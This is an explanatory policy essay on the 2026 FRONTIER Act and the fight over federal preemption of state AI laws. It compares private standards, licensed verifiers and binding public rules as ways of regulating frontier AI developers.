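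A lasting override of state law requires an act of Congress, and Jung (2026), in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, argued that it would therefore need a bipartisan compromise. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had just released a draft compromise, the Great American AI Act. It combined safety duties with a three-year ban on state laws about AI development, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the bill the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but thought its preemption was so broad that it would do more harm than good.

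### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan rewrote the draft and introduced it on July 23, 2026, as the FRONTIER Act, or H.R. 9925. The terms of the trade changed with each version:

| Version | What states could no longer regulate | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| June draft | AI development in general | Three years |
| July bill | Developers' disclosures about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reports | No end date |
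| November outline | Only what is less protective than the federal rules | Full text not released by late November |

The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a bill, would place duties on anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, with more for larger companies. A developer with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would have to publish a safety framework, follow it and hire an independent auditor every year. For companies above $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, a licensed private organization would also judge whether their precautions are good enough. Violations would cost up to $1 million a day.

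The penalty is small relative to the revenue of the biggest companies. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue would pay at most $365 million, or 0.7% of its revenue, for a single violation that lasted a whole year. Under the EU's AI Act, the same company could be fined up to $1.5 billion for breaking the rules on general-purpose models. The bill's emergency power is much stronger. If a model presents an imminent risk of catastrophe, the secretary of commerce could suspend its development or use, and a developer that disobeyed would face fines of up to $10 million a day and possible criminal charges.

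This power comes with protections for companies. The secretary would have to give written reasons for a final order and could renew it after 90 days only with a new finding. No other federal official, including the president, could restrict a model by any other route on the ground of imminent catastrophe. But a first, provisional order could last 45 days, and a court could normally review it only after the secretary issued a final order. That review would be slow compared with Anthropic's case against the Pentagon, in which the company got its first court order in 17 days.

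The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office confirms that the July bill's preemption clause was aimed at laws like those of California, New York and Illinois. States would lose the power to write some rules, but they would keep general laws that don't target AI developers, rules for businesses that use AI, protections for minors and rules for their own purchases. Their attorneys general could also choose to receive safety reports and help enforce the federal law by suing companies.

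The narrower clause won the bill support from Public Knowledge, an advocacy group that had criticized the June draft, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. Americans for Responsible Innovation, another advocacy group, still objected that the clause had no end date and that preemption would begin at once, while the market for private verifiers would take years to develop. The bill's text supports the objection about timing. Companies would not have to publish a framework or hire an auditor until a year after the bill became law, but states would immediately lose the power to enforce their own versions of these requirements.

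The group also feared that courts might apply the clause to ordinary laws protecting patients and consumers. This fear is plausible because one definition extends the clause to the reporting of "safety or security incidents involving an AI model," without limiting these to catastrophes or to frontier models. A company that makes hospital software could argue that a state can't require it to report errors. A judge might reject the argument because the heading above the definition refers to "frontier AI," but a patient would have to wait for the ruling.

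### After the midterm elections

The November 2026 elections changed each side's fallback. Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress and took full control of six more states. On November 19, Trahan released an outline that would turn the clause into "floor preemption," which would let state laws stand if they were more protective than the federal one. According to a Politico report described in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the new version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build new models. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him.

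A floor gives companies much less than they wanted, since they could still face different rules in different states. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), said the real question was whether there would be "a harmonized national approach or not." According to Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026), he argued that conflicting rules are especially costly for small businesses. The CCIA estimates that federal preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. But Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out that the estimate rests on the association's own assumptions, and that about $561 billion of it is tax revenue expected from faster adoption of AI.

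Alan Butler of EPIC wanted Congress to find the strongest state protections and match them. He thought the ordinary rules for resolving conflicts between state and federal law would then be enough. Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote the failed Utah bill, would have the federal government handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines and the states handle fraud, deepfakes and children's safety. He still opposed the three-year freeze in the June draft because "three years is a lifetime in AI." H.R. 9925 does not include the freeze.

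A floor also requires somebody to decide which law is more protective. Suppose a federal law gives companies 15 days to report an incident and requires an audit, while a state law gives them 72 hours and requires no audit. The state law is stricter on reporting but weaker on audits. If courts compare the laws point by point, companies must meet the state deadline and also do the federal audit. If courts compare the laws as a whole, the state may lose its shorter deadline. The final wording could therefore matter a great deal to companies.

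Despite their victory, the Democrats cannot set that wording alone. They hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, but most bills need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, and overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of both houses. They therefore need some Republican votes, and Republicans may ask for stronger preemption in return. None of the three panelists expected Congress to pass a comprehensive law within a year. In the meantime, the state laws remain, which gives companies that dislike them a reason to keep negotiating.

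### Private standards, licensed verifiers or public rules?

How easily companies can influence a law also depends on who fills in its details. Governments can leave the details to private standards bodies. Schruers suggested that an AI audit should build on established bodies, such as the International Organization for Standardization, so that everyone knows what an auditor is measuring. Supporters can argue that relying on these bodies limits capture of officials by giving them fewer decisions to make, and that a standard agreed among many companies and countries is hard for any one company to control.

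The companies as a group may still control a technical standard. Writing one takes years of meetings, and large companies can pay engineers to attend them, while consumer groups usually can't. Negotiated rulemaking had the same problem, but there an agency could reject the result, and here none can. A standard may also measure whether a company has a procedure and ignore whether the procedure makes anyone safer, as the Responsible Care codes often did.

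Jack Clark, later a co-founder of Anthropic, and the law professor Gillian Hadfield proposed a middle course in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019). A government would set the results it wants and license private regulators to achieve them. AI companies would have to hire one of these regulators, and the regulators would compete to find the cheapest and most effective methods. The government would oversee a few regulators instead of every detail of the technology, and could revoke the license of any regulator that failed.

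The FRONTIER Act's licensed organizations are close to this idea. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, says they would see a company's full operations and report to the company and the government every six months. An ordinary auditor under the bill would check only whether a developer follows its own framework, while a licensed organization would also judge whether the framework is adequate. That would fill a large gap in the White House accord. In its guide to common questions about the June draft, the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) argued that private organizations can adapt more quickly than a federal regulator.

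A verifier may try to please the company that pays it. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks chose and paid the agencies that rated the mortgage securities they issued, and the agencies gave top ratings to many that later collapsed. AI verifiers would have even fewer clients. If six developers were large enough to need a verifier, and three verifiers had two clients each, a verifier that lost one client would lose half its income.

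The bill includes safeguards against this. A verifier would have to prove its independence from the AI industry, and it could lose its license if models it had approved turned out to be too dangerous. Congress's auditors would report every year on how independent the verifiers were. But the bill also protects a licensed verifier from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe, even if it was careless. This protection may be necessary to persuade anyone to take the job, since one disaster could bankrupt a small organization. It also means that pressure on a verifier would come almost entirely from the government that licensed it, because victims could not add to that pressure by suing.

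The standard a verifier applies also leaves room for bargaining. Under the bill, precautions are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. A company could argue that a very useful model justifies a larger risk, and it would know better than anyone else how useful the model might be. The risk could fall on people with no connection to the company, even though many of the benefits would go to its customers.

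The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, prefers binding public rules. It proposes bans on the worst uses of AI, compulsory testing before and during use, limits on the data companies may collect, and stronger antitrust enforcement. It wants the people and organizations affected by AI to set the agenda. It also warns that a weak federal law could be as harmful as no law if it made the industry look regulated and stopped states from doing more.

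Clear prohibitions leave companies less to negotiate after a law has passed. Antitrust enforcement would go further and reduce the size of the companies themselves, which neither standards nor verifiers would do. But binding rules need a legislature willing to pass them, and companies can defeat strict rules before they become law, as SB 1047 shows. A fixed rule may also become outdated in such a fast-changing field. Public officials would also have to test compliance, so the government would need the technical staff that the other designs are meant to draw from the private sector.

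A legislature could combine these designs by banning a few dangerous practices, letting licensed verifiers check the rest, and referring to private standards on technical details. A public body could assign the verifiers to companies and pay them from an industry-wide fee, so that they depend less on the companies they check. Fiefia said that legislators in Utah were still considering how to avoid conflicts of interest when companies choose and pay their own auditors.

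### Where the bargaining goes

American and European experience suggests that when a government legislates, much of the bargaining shifts to how the law is drafted and enforced. Companies could not prevent the AI Act from applying, so they concentrated on the code of practice. New York and California passed laws without the outside evaluations that companies had opposed. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would let officials raise the thresholds for which companies are covered, but not lower them. Companies would therefore have reason to keep lobbying for higher thresholds, and some dangerous models could fall outside the law if a new method made them cheaper to train.

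Still, a company can gain less from any single negotiation over a law than over a pledge, even though the sides remain unequal. Meta could reject the EU code, but it still has to comply with the AI Act. Under the FRONTIER Act, the detailed rules would have to go through public notice and comment, unlike the White House accord. State attorneys general could also sue if federal officials lost interest, so a company would have to satisfy more than one government.

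A weak government may also be unable to pass such a law. In the models of bargaining under a threat of law, the government's strength comes from the legislature's willingness to act, so telling a deadlocked government to legislate is little help. Its position can improve suddenly, however, after an election or a disaster. A statute passed then preserves some of that strength after public attention has moved on, whereas a pledge depends on the threat of law remaining credible.

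Companies can use law in the same way. If Congress had passed the July bill in the summer of 2026, its preemption clause, which had no end date, would have bound the six states that Democrats took over in November. A party that expects to be weaker later has good reason to want its current advantage written into permanent law. An end date on preemption would force companies to bargain with Congress again, with whatever evidence the federal rules had produced by then.
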